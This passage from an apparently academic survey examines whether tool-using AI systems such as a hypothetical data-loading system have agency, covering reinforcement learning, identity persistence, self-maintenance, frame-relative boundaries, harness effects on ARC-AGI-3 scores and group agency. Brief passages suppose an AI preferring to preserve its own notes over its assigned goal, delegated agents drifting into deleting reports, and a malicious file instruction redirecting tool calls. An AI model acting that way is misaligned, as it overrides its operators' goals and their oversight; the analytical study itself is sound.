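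There is also a problem if the dimensions don't vary independently. Dung expects high levels of planning to go with general intelligence, and Chai and Railton define one of their capacities, expectation, as a combination of two others. If ratings rise and fall together, a single score would lose little information. But complete independence would be awkward too. With five independent ratings and no ties, the chance that one of two randomly chosen systems is ahead on all five is

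$$2\times\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5=\tfrac{1}{16}.$$

Dung's rule would then leave most pairs of systems unranked. The properties probably go together to some extent, and ratings of many AI systems would show how much, but Dung offers arguments and examples instead of such data. Even properties that usually go together can be worth rating separately, because there are exceptions. A language model may be good at planning but have no tools to act with, and giving it tools changes what it can do far more than you would expect from its planning score.

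### Whether agency is a natural kind

One objection is that agency may not be a natural kind, a category that reflects how the world is divided up whether or not anyone finds it useful. Gold is a natural kind, but weeds are not, because a weed is just a plant growing where somebody doesn't want it. Similarly, "agency" may just be a convenient summary of facts about how a system maintains its boundary, uses information and models itself. People who forget that it is a summary may assume that every system with a few of these features is an unfinished version of a perfect goal-pursuer, and expect it to develop the rest.

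Chai and Railton reply that their seven capacities form a "functional kind", because together they allow a system to pursue a goal over time and in changing circumstances. The capacities may also tend to occur together because of how agents arise. *Three types of constraints in the space of agents*, a forum post that starts from biological agents, argues that pressures on how agents arise make some designs likely and others almost impossible. If so, agency would resemble a biological species, whose members share many features because of common causes, even if its boundary is blurred.

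Agency may be a natural kind in biology but only a loose group of properties in AI systems. Dung observes that all living things have at least some goal-directedness, autonomy and efficacy, while AI systems can have one without another. An organism that couldn't act on its surroundings would presumably soon die, but a company can sell a chatbot that only produces text.

In *Nature, agency, and the nature of agency*, Walden (2018) takes a middle position, arguing that agency is an essentially contested kind, as art is. Disagreement about what counts as agency, like disagreement about what counts as art, needn't mean that the thing itself is an illusion.

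A profile of agency may only need to be useful. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, point out that explanations in terms of goals can be shorter than algorithmic ones and can suggest hypotheses about how something works, though they risk leaving things out. Dung's account is meant to work whether its five dimensions capture the nature of agency or are merely useful for comparing systems. But whether the properties reliably occur together in software affects how far an engineer can generalise. If they don't, finding that L keeps trying after a failed load is little evidence that it plans far ahead or acts for reasons, and the engineer has to test for each property.

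## The view that origin, persistence and self-maintenance matter too

The company could train a second model on thousands of records of System L at work, until the copy made the same tool calls as L in every situation. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that this copy would not be an agent even if L was, because the two learned in different ways. Other critics doubt that L itself is an agent, some because they think too little of it stays the same from one call to the next, and others because it does nothing to keep itself in existence.

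### Learning from consequences

Butlin builds on the work of the philosopher Fred Dretske, who held that a bird that has learned to peck at red pellets is acting when it pecks. The bird's visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. Pecking then brings food, so the bird learns to peck whenever it is in that state. A thermostat also has an internal state that tracks the temperature and switches on the heating, but it isn't acting, because its makers built that connection and the thermostat didn't learn it.

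Butlin objects that Dretske's account counts AlexNet, a 2012 program that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, as an agent. For each training picture, software compared AlexNet's answer with the correct label and adjusted the weights. AlexNet developed an internal pattern for pandas and came to answer "panda" when that pattern occurred, much as the bird came to peck. Like a heart, AlexNet has a function that it can perform well or badly, but it doesn't pursue any goal.

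AlexNet was trained with supervised learning, in which the feedback specifies the right output for each input and outputs don't affect later inputs. In reinforcement learning, a program receives only a reward and a new situation, which depends partly on what it just did. To do well, it has to learn to reach situations where rewards are available. Butlin therefore calls something an agent if and only if it produces some outputs selectively in response to inputs, through a process that includes learning and is sensitive to instrumental value. Such a process uses information about how outputs affect later inputs, and its function is to increase reward over a whole episode.

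One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After each action, the program moves its estimate in the direction of

$$R+\gamma\,Q(s',a')-Q(s,a),$$

where $R$ is the reward it has just received, $s'$ is the new situation, $a'$ is the best action there, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. Suppose a program earns 1 for loading a file and nothing for finding it. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9, start every estimate at zero, and move it by half the difference each time. After the first run, the estimate for loading is 0.5 and the estimate for finding is still 0. On the second run, finding the file leads to a situation where the best estimate is 0.5, so the estimate for finding rises by half of 0.45, to 0.225. The program now puts a value on finding the file because of what it makes possible.

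Butlin makes agency depend on this history. A program whose weights no longer change is still an agent if earlier reinforcement learning explains its outputs, but a supervised imitation of it is not, because its own training never responded to the effects of its outputs. Butlin accepts that a perfect replica of a human formed by chance in a swamp would not immediately be an agent either. Programs that solve bandit problems also generally aren't agents on this view, because their choices don't change the situation they face next. Kenton and colleagues' procedure, by contrast, labels a bandit algorithm's choice a decision.

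### Language models with two kinds of training

A language model first learns to predict the next word in existing text. Its outputs during this training don't affect its later inputs, so Butlin concludes that a model with no further training is not an agent.

Models in tool-using systems usually get further training, which can take either form. *Generative to Agentic AI* (2025) notes that developers often teach tool use by supervised learning, from descriptions of problems paired with the right API calls. *SENTINEL* (2026) describes the alternative, in which a model calls tools in a working environment, receives the results, and earns rewards for completing the task or for good intermediate steps. *Mind the Tool Failures* (2026) says this training can teach models when to call a tool as well as how.

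Reinforcement learning on tool calls seems to meet Butlin's conditions. In one widely used method, a model attempts the same task several times, and the training software compares the rewards. Suppose a model attempts the sales job four times and succeeds only when it reads the column headings first. The successful attempt earns 1 and the others earn 0, so the average is 0.25. The successful attempt is 0.75 above that average, and each of the others is 0.25 below it. Training then makes every step of the successful attempt more likely, including reading the headings, which by itself loaded nothing. The method doesn't record where each step leads, but neither does Monte Carlo control, an older method that Butlin accepts. The total reward only has to reflect what the steps made possible.

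L could therefore have become an agent during its second stage of training. Butlin thinks reinforcement learners become agents gradually, as learning explains more of what they do. It would be hard to say how far this has gone in L, because the first stage probably supplied most of its knowledge of scripts and databases. If L's model had learned tool use only from examples, Butlin's conditions would exclude it.

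Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, goes further and argues that systems which search ahead with a model of their environment can do something that may reasonably be called acting for reasons. A simple program of this kind stores one table of what follows each action and another of the reward in each situation, then searches several steps ahead for the highest total reward. Dung's objection that such a program can't reflect on its calculations applies here too. Language models are well suited to predicting what comes next, but to plan in this sense L would also have to evaluate the predicted results and choose its actions by them. If L backed up a table before a data load that might overwrite it, that would be some evidence of planning, although L might only have learned a habit of making backups.

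### What a history adds

One objection is that L and its copy are equally good at getting the sales into the database. Butlin would answer that their outputs have different explanations. L reads the headings because doing so led to success, while the copy reads them because L did. But L's success also explains why those steps are in the copy's training records. Butlin anticipates this point and says that instrumental value explains only where the records came from, since the copy's learning process wasn't sensitive to that value.

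The two systems do differ in this way, but the difference is in how they acquired their capacity to steer outcomes, not in whether they have it. If agency is that capacity, a system's history is evidence about whether it has agency. In practice, a copy trained on a finite set of records may match L only on nights like those in the records. History can also suggest which goal a system has. If L's training rewarded the database's report of success rather than the presence of the stored rows, an engineer should expect L to stop when it gets a false report of success.

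Calling a program an "agent" adds nothing to this evidence. Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, calls reinforcement learning algorithms the basis for agency in artificial systems. *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents* points out that researchers were already calling reinforcement learning programs "agents" by 1995, before modern deep learning, and considers the programs' success at games and robotics only weak evidence that reinforcement learning produces agency.

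### Whether there is one agent that lasts

Perrier and Bennett raise a more basic doubt. To say that a system plans or pursues goals, they argue, we must first be able to pick it out and recognise it later. They set four conditions, which they consider necessary for agency but not sufficient:

- Identifiability: an observer can distinguish the agent from its surroundings and from other agents.
- Continuity: the agent remains recognisably the same during one run, even as it adapts.
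- Persistence: it remains the same across separate runs, and small disturbances don't transform it.
- Consistency: its descriptions, aims and actions don't contradict one another.

In their view, language models put all four in doubt. A model keeps no record of one call when it processes the next. It generates words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A slight change in the prompt's wording can also change the answer greatly. The model has access to the world only through text, so misleading text can change the situation it responds to.

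Perrier and Bennett accept that a scaffold reduces these defects but deny that it eliminates them. Saved notes only add to the model's prompt without changing the model itself, and the next output can still contradict them. Memory can even make agents harder to tell apart, because two systems may share a model and some of their notes, or one system may switch between several sets of notes.

Tool use is easier to trace because a log shows each call, and the tools' strict formats make the output more predictable. But the same model still writes the calls, so a malicious instruction in a file could redirect them. A planning module has the model write out its steps and sometimes review them. The plan is still text from the model, and one contradiction in it can make the rest go wrong. Perrier and Bennett suspect that, in general, removing the instability would also remove much of what makes language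 models versatile.

Perrier and Bennett consider the objection that other agents have these problems too, since people change, and that a model's weights retain information much as memory does. They reply that researchers can't reliably locate particular memories in the weights and that recall from them can be wrong. They accept that people and companies vary. But they argue that a person persists however anyone describes them and that stable legal practices keep a company in existence, while an agent that exists because a prompt describes it has no comparable support.

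Another objection is that identity doesn't matter as long as the system works. Perrier and Bennett agree that this is largely an empirical question and that an unstable identity may do little harm in some uses, but they expect it to be harmful in complex, high-stakes planning.

### Measuring how much an agent changes

In *Agent Identity Evals*, Perrier and Bennett (2025) turned the four conditions into scores and added a fifth for recovery after a disturbance. They gave a simulated agent a description of itself, had it interact with a second language model, and compared its later self-descriptions with the original. The similarity fell over time.

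Their persistence score compares the accounts that an agent gives of itself in $D$ sessions. Let $c_t$ be the difference between the accounts in session $t$ and the next session, and let $c_{\max}$ be the largest difference between any two accounts. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the score is

$$\mathcal{P}=1-\frac{c_1+c_2+\dots+c_{D-1}}{(D-1)\,c_{\max}}.$$

The score is flawed because it divides each change by the largest difference in the set. Suppose an agent's account changes by 0.02 each time over three sessions, and the first and last differ by 0.04. Its score is about 0.5. An agent with changes of 0.4 and an overall difference of 0.8 also scores about 0.5, although it drifted twenty times as far.

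*Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) avoids this by measuring continuity as $1-d(s_u,s_{u-1})$, where $s_u$ is the scaffold's state at step $u$ and $d$ measures how much two states differ. L would probably score high on such a measure, since its instruction and tool descriptions stay in the prompt throughout the run.

Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Identity Is More Than Recall*, tested three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. They invented sixteen identities, each with a name, a mission and a "parent", the identity that came before it. The software reloaded the identity from a file for every conversation. When asked directly for the parent, the agents named it all 48 times. When asked for four sentences on who they were, where they came from, what they were there to do and how they addressed their collaborator, they named the parent in only 1 of 48 answers. In a follow-up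 with eight identities, naming the required details in the question raised the number of answers that contained all three identifiers from none to seven.

The researchers took only one answer per condition, but the contrast is large. The agents' memory worked, and how they used it depended heavily on the wording, as Perrier and Bennett would expect. However, "where you come from" is a vague way to ask for a parent's name, and leaving the name out doesn't contradict anything, so the result isn't evidence that the agents' goals were unstable.

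### State outside the model

L's model lacks a lasting state, which is a defect, but L has one, at least during a run, because the scaffold keeps the record. A system's functional description is the same whether it stores its record in weights, a file or a prompt, provided the record influences later behaviour in the same way.

The importance of randomness and sensitivity to wording depends on what the observer compares. Suppose an engineer writes L's instruction in ten different ways and runs each version once. Perrier and Bennett's consistency score is the proportion of pairs of runs that agree, and ten runs make 45 pairs. If L writes a different script each time, comparing the scripts exactly gives a score of 0. If nine runs store the correct rows and one fails, 36 of the 45 pairs of databases agree, for a score of 0.8. The database comparison is the relevant one for steering outcomes.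 If rewording the instruction often made L fail, ordinary tests of its behaviour would show that without a separate identity condition.

L can also detect only what its tools report in text. But every agent has limited senses, and developers can give L better tools.

Persistence across runs is harder to dismiss, because L forgets the new server every night. Whether this counts against its agency depends on how long the goal lasts. Continuity within one run may be enough for a job that ends at six in the morning, but a system meant to improve the company's sales reports over a year needs something that carries over between runs.

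### Systems that keep themselves going

A bacterium has goals that nobody assigned to it. Its metabolism produces the membrane and the chemical network that the metabolism needs to continue. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, argue that this makes some things good or bad for the bacterium. Sugar keeps the process going and poison breaks it down, so a bacterium swimming towards sugar is meeting a need of its own.

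They find nothing like this in ChatGPT. People and machines maintain it, and a conversation doesn't change its weights. It doesn't risk falling apart if it performs badly, and the standard used to train it came from outside. They add that such models can often identify their errors when asked but don't do so unprompted.

Barandiaran and Almendros are less negative about whether the system is the source of what it does. A bare model is like something rolling downhill after a push from the prompt. Memory, planning and tools let it partly reshape the slope as it goes, which makes the system more of a source of its behaviour. Barandiaran and Almendros still call that behaviour an operation, whose purpose someone else defines, rather than an action.

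On this view, an agent doesn't need a metabolism. A person's habits can also form a network that keeps itself going, because acting on the habits strengthens them. Someone who struggles to get a sentence right because they are a philosopher is helping to maintain that identity. A machine with a similar organisation might qualify as an agent too.

Suppose the company stops wanting the sales file. If the file then doesn't load, that is no longer a failure, even though nothing about L has changed. But a starving bacterium is in trouble regardless of what anyone wants.

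L corrects some errors without a person asking, as when the database rejected its dates. The remark about unnoticed errors therefore fits tool-using systems less well than it fits chatbots. But this doesn't answer the main argument, because L still took its standard of success from the company.

A better reply is that pursuing a goal doesn't require having a stake in it. A firefighter who enters a burning building is acting, even though she risks her life. Barandiaran and Almendros could say that she is maintaining her identity as a firefighter, but then almost any committed behaviour would count as self-maintenance. The company could also give L the job of monitoring the server it runs on and moving to another if that one fails. L would then do more to stay in existence, but it wouldn't be any better at repairing and loading sales files.

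Self-maintenance therefore looks like a further property that some agents have. Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that language models lack *autonomous* agency, but L could lack that and still be able to steer outcomes toward a goal.

### A threshold without life or consciousness

van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, also want a clear line between agents and everything else, but one that a machine could cross without being alive or conscious. For them, an agent is a system that things can be "up to". It is up to a cat whether it scratches the couch, but not whether it sheds hair.

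What is up to an agent depends on its accessible history (what it has learned and achieved as an individual), its adaptive repertoire (the things it can do, which can grow) and its environment. The agent's actions and goals change these factors, which then influence what it does next. An agent can also form new goals while pursuing the ones it started with. For example, a capuchin monkey that learns from others to crack open food with a stone may begin trying to crack open any object it finds.

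van Lier and Muñoz-Gil apply this standard to two systems from 2023. Smallville is a simulated town where a language model controls each character. The characters start with a short biography, save their experiences, and periodically draw general conclusions from them. After researchers prompted a character called Isabella to hold a Valentine's party, she invited nine others. Three of those invited more, and the guests who accepted changed their plans. van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think that these characters fit their account inside the simulation, but the characters sometimes retrieved the wrong memory or embellished what they knew, and might not cope outside it.

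The other system, Coscientist, carries out real chemistry experiments. Its language model can search the web, read manuals, run code and control laboratory equipment. But it can't add to these four abilities, and it starts from scratch after each experiment, so van Lier and Muñoz-Gil don't count it as an agent. They suggest combining its access to the physical world with the memory of Smallville's characters and the ability to learn or write new tools.

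L also fails to qualify because it starts each night without a history of its own. It can write whatever script it needs, so its repertoire is more flexible than Coscientist's appears to be on their account. L might pass if the scaffold saved L's notes and most useful scripts, and L used them to form new goals. But this would not change what L could do on its first night. The threshold is therefore better for identifying an individual that develops over weeks than for judging agency within a single run.

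### Goals from someone else

L's goal comes from its prompt, and the company can replace it by writing one sentence. Wong, in *Interrogating artificial agency*, discusses the proposal that machines act only on behalf of people and organisations, so their agency depends on human agency. Wong replies that a system whose agency depends on ours can still act. An employee who files a tax return for her employer has still acted, although the goal was the employer's.

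The comparison isn't perfect, because the employee took the job for reasons of her own, such as the salary, and can resign. She adopted her employer's goal because of goals she already had. A company is more like L in one respect, since its founders gave it its original purposes. But the people who run the company have their own goals and can change those purposes.

Even the employee's own goals come partly from needs she didn't choose, such as hunger. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil accept that every autonomous system starts with goals from a designer or, figuratively, from nature. So an outside origin can't disqualify a goal by itself.

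Butlin's account suggests that a prompt's goal might count as L's if training rewarded the model for completing whatever task the prompt described. Completing such tasks would then be the goal the model acquired through training, and tonight's prompt would supply the details, roughly as a manager's request does for an employee who already aims to do her job. Without such training, the prompt would only influence which text came next.

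When someone takes away a system's assigned goal, a system with goals of its own should behave differently from one without them. If the company cancels the sales job, L has nothing left to do, while a system whose own goal was to keep complete sales records might go on collecting them. L could also develop a new goal that outlasts its original purpose. After a month of late files, it might start reminding shops to send them earlier. If it kept sending reminders after learning that the job was over, they would no longer serve the company's goal.

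Goals of this kind might also show up across unrelated jobs. One simple model is

$$U=U_{\text{given}}+w\,U_{\text{own}},$$

where $w$ is the weight that the system gives to a goal of its own. An engineer could set twenty different jobs, each with two equally good methods, only one of which preserves the system's notes. A system that chose at random would preserve them at least 18 times with probability $211/2^{20}$, or about 0.0002. If it did preserve them that often, the engineer could make that method slightly less likely to succeed and see how much of the assigned goal the system would give up.

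A positive result would show a preference that didn't come from any one prompt, though it might still have come from training. Developers train models to refuse certain harmful requests, for example, however the prompt is worded. Barandiaran and Almendros would presumably call a trained preference borrowed too, because it doesn't arise from what the system needs to keep itself going.

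## Where does the agent end: the model, its scaffold or the whole system?

Whether System L's goal counts as its own depends partly on where we draw the system's boundary. The company wrote the instruction, so the goal comes from outside if L is only the model and its scaffold, but from inside if L also includes the company. The night's work is the same either way. Abel and colleagues argue that every verdict on agency depends on four such choices, including the choice of boundary.

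### Four choices behind a verdict

Before judging whether a system has agency, an observer has to decide where the agent ends. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person wielding a stick, which could count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. Software allows even more options. If a program learns with a neural network, the agent could include the whole network and its source of random numbers, or only the last few layers, in which case the earlier layers are part of the environment that supplies the inputs. The choice of boundary can even change which policy is best.

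The observer must also choose causal variables to decide whether the system is the source of what it does. A bird flapping its wings seems to be the source of that movement, while a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball does not. For this point, Abel and colleagues rely on Kenton and colleagues, who concede that their own causal test finds agents only relative to the variables in the graph. If an engineer records only whether L ran and how many rows arrived, the graph has no variable for L's choice of tool, so the test cannot detect that choice.

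The third choice is a standard for which goals count as meaningful. The observer needs one because it is always possible to find a goal that fits a given behaviour. Researchers have proposed several standards, such as simplicity and usefulness for prediction, and these can lead to different conclusions.

Finally, the observer has to say what counts as adapting. In 1963 the engineer Lotfi Zadeh wrote that every system is adaptive with respect to something, so it matters what the system adapts to. A rule that turns on the heating whenever the room is cold adapts if any change in output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change, because it always gives the same response to the same temperature.

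Agency requires all four conditions, so Abel and colleagues conclude that agency is relative to the frame too. They call their argument purely philosophical and leave a mathematical definition of a frame and a formal proof to later work.

### Whether the choice is arbitrary

Abel and colleagues also call these choices "arbitrary", which is a stronger claim. Let $V(s,f)$ be the verdict on system $s$ in frame $f$. The verdict depends on the frame if

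$$V(s,f_1)\neq V(s,f_2)\quad\text{for some frames } f_1 \text{ and } f_2.$$

Their examples support this for many systems. But the choice between $f_1$ and $f_2$ is arbitrary only if there is no good reason to prefer one, and the examples don't show that there is none. A train passenger may be moving at 0 km/h relative to her seat and 200 km/h relative to the ground. Her speed depends on the frame, but anyone who wants to know when she will arrive has a good reason to measure it relative to the ground.

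Abel and colleagues seem to leave room for such reasons. They ask which principles for choosing a frame are defensible, and suggest that one could choose the frame with the most predictive or explanatory power. If that principle is sound, the choice isn't arbitrary. Perhaps they mean only that the system doesn't determine the frame, which is a weaker claim and easier to accept.

Some verdicts also hold under every reasonable standard. The broken thermostat, stuck on one output, has a goal by a loose standard. But if we draw the boundary around the thermostat alone, it fails even the loosest standard of adaptation that Abel and colleagues describe.

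*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026), a later formal account, also makes agency depend on the investigator's choices. The investigator must first specify what counts as outside the system, which things count as objects, how long to watch, and how the system maintains itself. To be an agent, the system must then be able to stay within safe limits, remain recognisable, and make a difference to what is outside. The paper says that this relativity is "not an arbitrary observer effect", because the choices specify what the investigator is describing. It compares systems only when these choices are the same for each.

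Comparing two systems at the same boundary can give a more stable answer than judging one system alone. If the boundary includes each system's software, L adapts to more changes than System P when the goal is to get the sales into the database. If it also includes their developers, both systems can adapt to a new file server, though L and its developers will usually do so faster. If it includes only the language models, P and L may tie, since they could contain the same model. P isn't more adaptable than L at any of these boundaries.

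*A Matter of Time* (2026) gives a different answer, based on living things. Researchers sometimes define a boundary as a Markov blanket, a set of variables that statistically separates inside from outside. Once you know their values, looking at the outside tells you nothing more about the inside. *A Matter of Time* holds that such boundaries are meaningful only after researchers have identified a living organisation by how it maintains itself. L would then have only the boundaries that engineers draw, unlike a cell, which would have its own.

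This may well be the right way to find the boundary of a cell, but it helps with software only if self-maintenance is necessary for agency, and L can steer outcomes without maintaining itself. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* addresses the regress of observers that worried Barandiaran and colleagues. It looks for the start of an action in laws that apply to the agent only at a coarse level of description, rather than in the agent's boundary. The regress seems avoidable in L's case anyway, because an engineer can say which programs belong to L without anyone first defining the engineer's own boundary.

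### System L with three boundaries

The boundary matters most for adaptation. L's weights stay fixed while its responses change with the record, and the choice of boundary determines which of these facts describes L's rule. If the boundary runs around the model alone, the whole prompt $x$ is an input, and the rule is a fixed probability $M(y\mid x)$ for each output $y$. If the boundary also takes in the scaffold, the input is only the latest tool result $o$, the record $r$ of everything earlier is inside the system, and the rule at that point in the run is

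$$\pi_r(y\mid o)=M(y\mid r,o),$$

which changes as the record grows. Suppose the folder listing shows yesterday's file. At the start of a run, L responds by reading the first lines. If the same listing comes back after L has repaired the dates, L responds by loading the file.

| Boundary | Does its rule change during a run? | Where the goal comes from | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | No | Outside, in the prompt | Not an agent |
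| Model and scaffold | Yes | Outside, in the company's instruction | An agent with a goal from someone else |
| Model, scaffold and company | Yes, and people can also change the tools and the instruction | Inside | An agent with its own goal, though people supply much of the agency |

In the table, a system counts as adapting only if it changes its rule. Under the looser standard, where any change of output counts, the model alone would also adapt. Two people could therefore agree on the boundary and still disagree about whether the model adapts.

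For most questions about L, there is a good reason to prefer the middle row. The university textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines such a system as a language model plus a harness, or scaffold. It compares the harness's storage with the notebook in an argument by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who held that a notebook can be part of someone's memory if the person consults it reliably. L's scaffold supplies the record on every call, which is more reliable than most people are about consulting a notebook. The sales database is more naturally treated as part of what L acts on, because L's job is to change it and other programs also write to it.

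The choice also affects which evidence applies. Van Duijn and colleagues found that nearly all research on what language models represent internally studies models by themselves, and very little studies models acting through a harness. Findings about models by themselves may not hold for L.

A different boundary is better for other purposes. A company choosing between two models for the same scaffold should compare the models. A court deciding who must pay for lost sales data would want to include the company that gave L access to the database.

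### How much the scaffold contributes

The software around a model, called its harness, can greatly affect how well the model performs. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to explore each game to discover its rules and aim. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a best score of 62.7 per cent for the model with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another.

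With the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote, like someone who has to put down a puzzle after every move and pick it up again from a page of notes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also kept the model's reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize couldn't read. When the conversation grew long, the Provider Adapter used compaction, which replaces earlier material with a shorter version.

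The two best scores came from different settings for how much the model reasons. ARC Prize also reported both harnesses at each setting:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At the maximum reasoning setting, Astra scored 35.9 points higher with the Provider Adapter than with the standard harness. Changing the reasoning setting moved scores by up to 45 points in the standard harness, but by only about 3 in the Provider Adapter. As The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, Astra with no extra reasoning in the Provider Adapter beat Astra with maximum reasoning in the standard harness by 34 points. ARC Prize found that the Provider Adapter used about half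 as many tokens as the standard harness on the runs that both solved.

OpenAI had run a similar comparison on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model scored 13.3 per cent on the public games with the official harness, which discarded its private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the same model but retained its reasoning and compacted older messages instead of dropping them, the score rose to 38.3 per cent and the model produced only about a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48 per cent.

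OpenAI was testing its own model and recommending its own settings, so it had an interest in the result. It also reports the two changes together, so readers can't tell how much each contributed. ARC Prize's later comparison is more independent and shows an effect in the same direction, but it also combines the two changes.

Neither comparison shows that the scaffold matters more than the model. The Next Web notes that Sol's widely quoted score of 7.8 per cent came from the standard harness, with which Astra scored 62.7 per cent. Changing the model therefore added about 55 points with the harness held roughly constant. The effects of the model and scaffold also interact. OpenAI says it trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, so a scaffold that discards it puts them in conditions they weren't trained for. A model trained without that reasoning might gain less from keeping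 it.

Developers can put a similar loop in the scaffold or in the model itself. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the competition, identifies the refinement loop as the main theme of 2025. In this loop, a program makes an attempt, gets feedback, and improves it. Some entrants built the loop in software around a commercial model, while others had a small network adjust its own weights as it worked on a task. This fits the view that agency doesn't depend on which component adapts.

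### What a score shows about agency

ARC-AGI-3 measures capability by recording whether a system completes the games and how efficiently. A program with a stored list of winning moves for every game could score very highly without adapting to anything. A system with a poor memory might pursue the right goal at every step and still score badly because it keeps forgetting what it has tried.

The scores are indirect evidence about agency. The games are unfamiliar and have no instructions, so a stored list of moves is unlikely to explain success on unpublished games. Changing the harness also affects the record $r$ that lets L's rule change during a run. If the scaffold deletes most of the record, the system has less experience to adapt to.

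To measure the effect on agency more directly, a tester could swap two of the controls halfway through a game and count how many moves each system makes before it changes its strategy. If Astra adjusted after three moves with the Provider Adapter and after thirty with the standard harness, the harness would have changed how quickly the system adapts as well as its score. The published scores don't separate faster adaptation from other advantages of a better memory, such as not having to work out the same rule twice.

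ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness, which let it write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict where patrols would go. ARC Prize says these results show the combined performance of the model and its tools. The same is true of the results from the other two harnesses, since a model can't play a game without software to pass it the board and carry out its moves.

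### Whether a group can be an agent

In System C, the controller never reads the sales file, and the worker that writes scripts never touches the database. When the database rejects the dates, the loading worker reports the error, the controller sends the script-writing worker a request for a script that reorders them, and the loading worker tries again. Together, the four models solve a problem that none of them could solve alone.

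Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, argue that a system can have more agency than its parts. They build on Kenton and colleagues' causal definition. A system has what they call functional agency if it can do three things:

- generate actions in the direction of an objective, using information from its environment;
- represent how actions are related to outcomes;
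- change its behaviour when that relation changes, so that it does at least as well as before.

Each of these comes in degrees. A thermostat reacts to the temperature but has no model of outcomes and doesn't adapt, so it lacks functional agency. Miehling and colleagues say a language model by itself has a limited model of outcomes, made up of correlations between prompts and responses. A system with tools could improve this model by acting, comparing the result with what it predicted, and correcting itself.

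They add that a group can set goals its members can't set alone. When one agent gives part of its task to another, it creates a goal for that second agent. In a long chain of such assignments, the original instruction limits each successive agent's goal less. For example, C's controller might ask for a faster way to read files, the first worker might ask for more disk space, and the second might start deleting old reports.

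Miehling and colleagues support these claims mainly with research on people and brains, not with experiments on AI systems. They also say that tools have no agency because something else must call them with well-defined inputs, but agency depends on how a component behaves after it is called. The controller calls C's workers in much the same way as a tool is called, and a worker that corrects its own script seems to meet all three conditions to some degree.

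The predictive test in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* doesn't depend on finding a leader, so we can still apply it to C if someone objects that the controller is the only agent there and the workers are its tools. The test compares a detailed causal model of all the members with a simpler model in which a single agent with a single goal replaces some of them. The group counts as a collective agent if both models make the same predictions, including predictions about what happens when someone intervenes.

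The paper's main example is actor-critic learning, a common kind of reinforcement learning. One component, the critic, predicts the reward $q(a)$ for an action $a$ and tries to make that prediction close to the real reward $r$. The other, the actor, chooses $a$ to make the predicted reward high. Neither component has the goal of making $r$ high. But we can predict how the pair will behave by treating it as a single agent with that goal, so a group can have a goal that none of its members has.

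The paper also proves that grouping members cannot produce an agent that responds to its circumstances if every member involved in a decision follows a rule that stays the same whatever happens elsewhere. The proof assumes that the simpler model keeps all the detail of what the decision depends on. Connecting fixed scripts therefore isn't enough to make them an agent. C's models have fixed weights too, but their responses change with the record during a run, so the result doesn't obviously exclude C.

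Whether a group can usefully be treated as one agent also depends on how its members combine their decisions. In a simulation, 1,000 citizens of five countries voted on how much their countries would pollute. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax might, and predicted the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent. Compared with a forecast that ignored the changes, the prediction error was 95.0 per cent smaller when voters had to pay the costs they imposed on others, and 88.6 per cent smaller when the median vote won. It was 9.3 per cent larger than that forecast's error when a randomly chosen citizen decided. The researchers present this as a simplified illustration, but it suggests a similar check for C. If code picked one worker's proposal at random at every step, assuming that C had a single goal would probably be a poor way to predict its behaviour.

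The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit ask for more in *Group Agency* (2011). For them, an agent represents how things are, has motives for how they should be, and acts on both. To be an agent, a group must therefore keep its judgements consistent, which majority voting can't guarantee. Suppose C had no controller and its three workers voted on whether to load a file, all accepting that they should load it only if it was complete and in the right format.

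| | Is the file complete? | Is the format right? | Should we load it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First worker | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second worker | Yes | No | No |
| Third worker | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each worker's judgements are consistent, but the majority votes are not, because they accept both conditions for loading the file and reject loading it. List and Pettit conclude that a group agent needs some way of forming judgements as a whole, even if this means overruling the majority on one of the questions. C's controller can do this by reading all the reports and settling on one view of the file. By these standards, C can reasonably be called a group agent, if language models can represent things and have motives at all.

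Groups of AI agents can also form without anyone planning them. METR reported in August 2026 that agents meant to work separately had coordinated on a large scale.

### Agency as something people grant

All of these accounts treat agency as a property of some system, even if the system is a group. *Agents Without Agency* (Timaite and Castelle, 2025) rejects that assumption. Drawing on sociology and anthropology, Timaite and Castelle argue that agency is something people attribute to one another, and that it makes no sense without accountability. They think it is a mistake to ask how much agency a model has, or to claim, as Chan and colleagues do, that AI systems are becoming more agentic.

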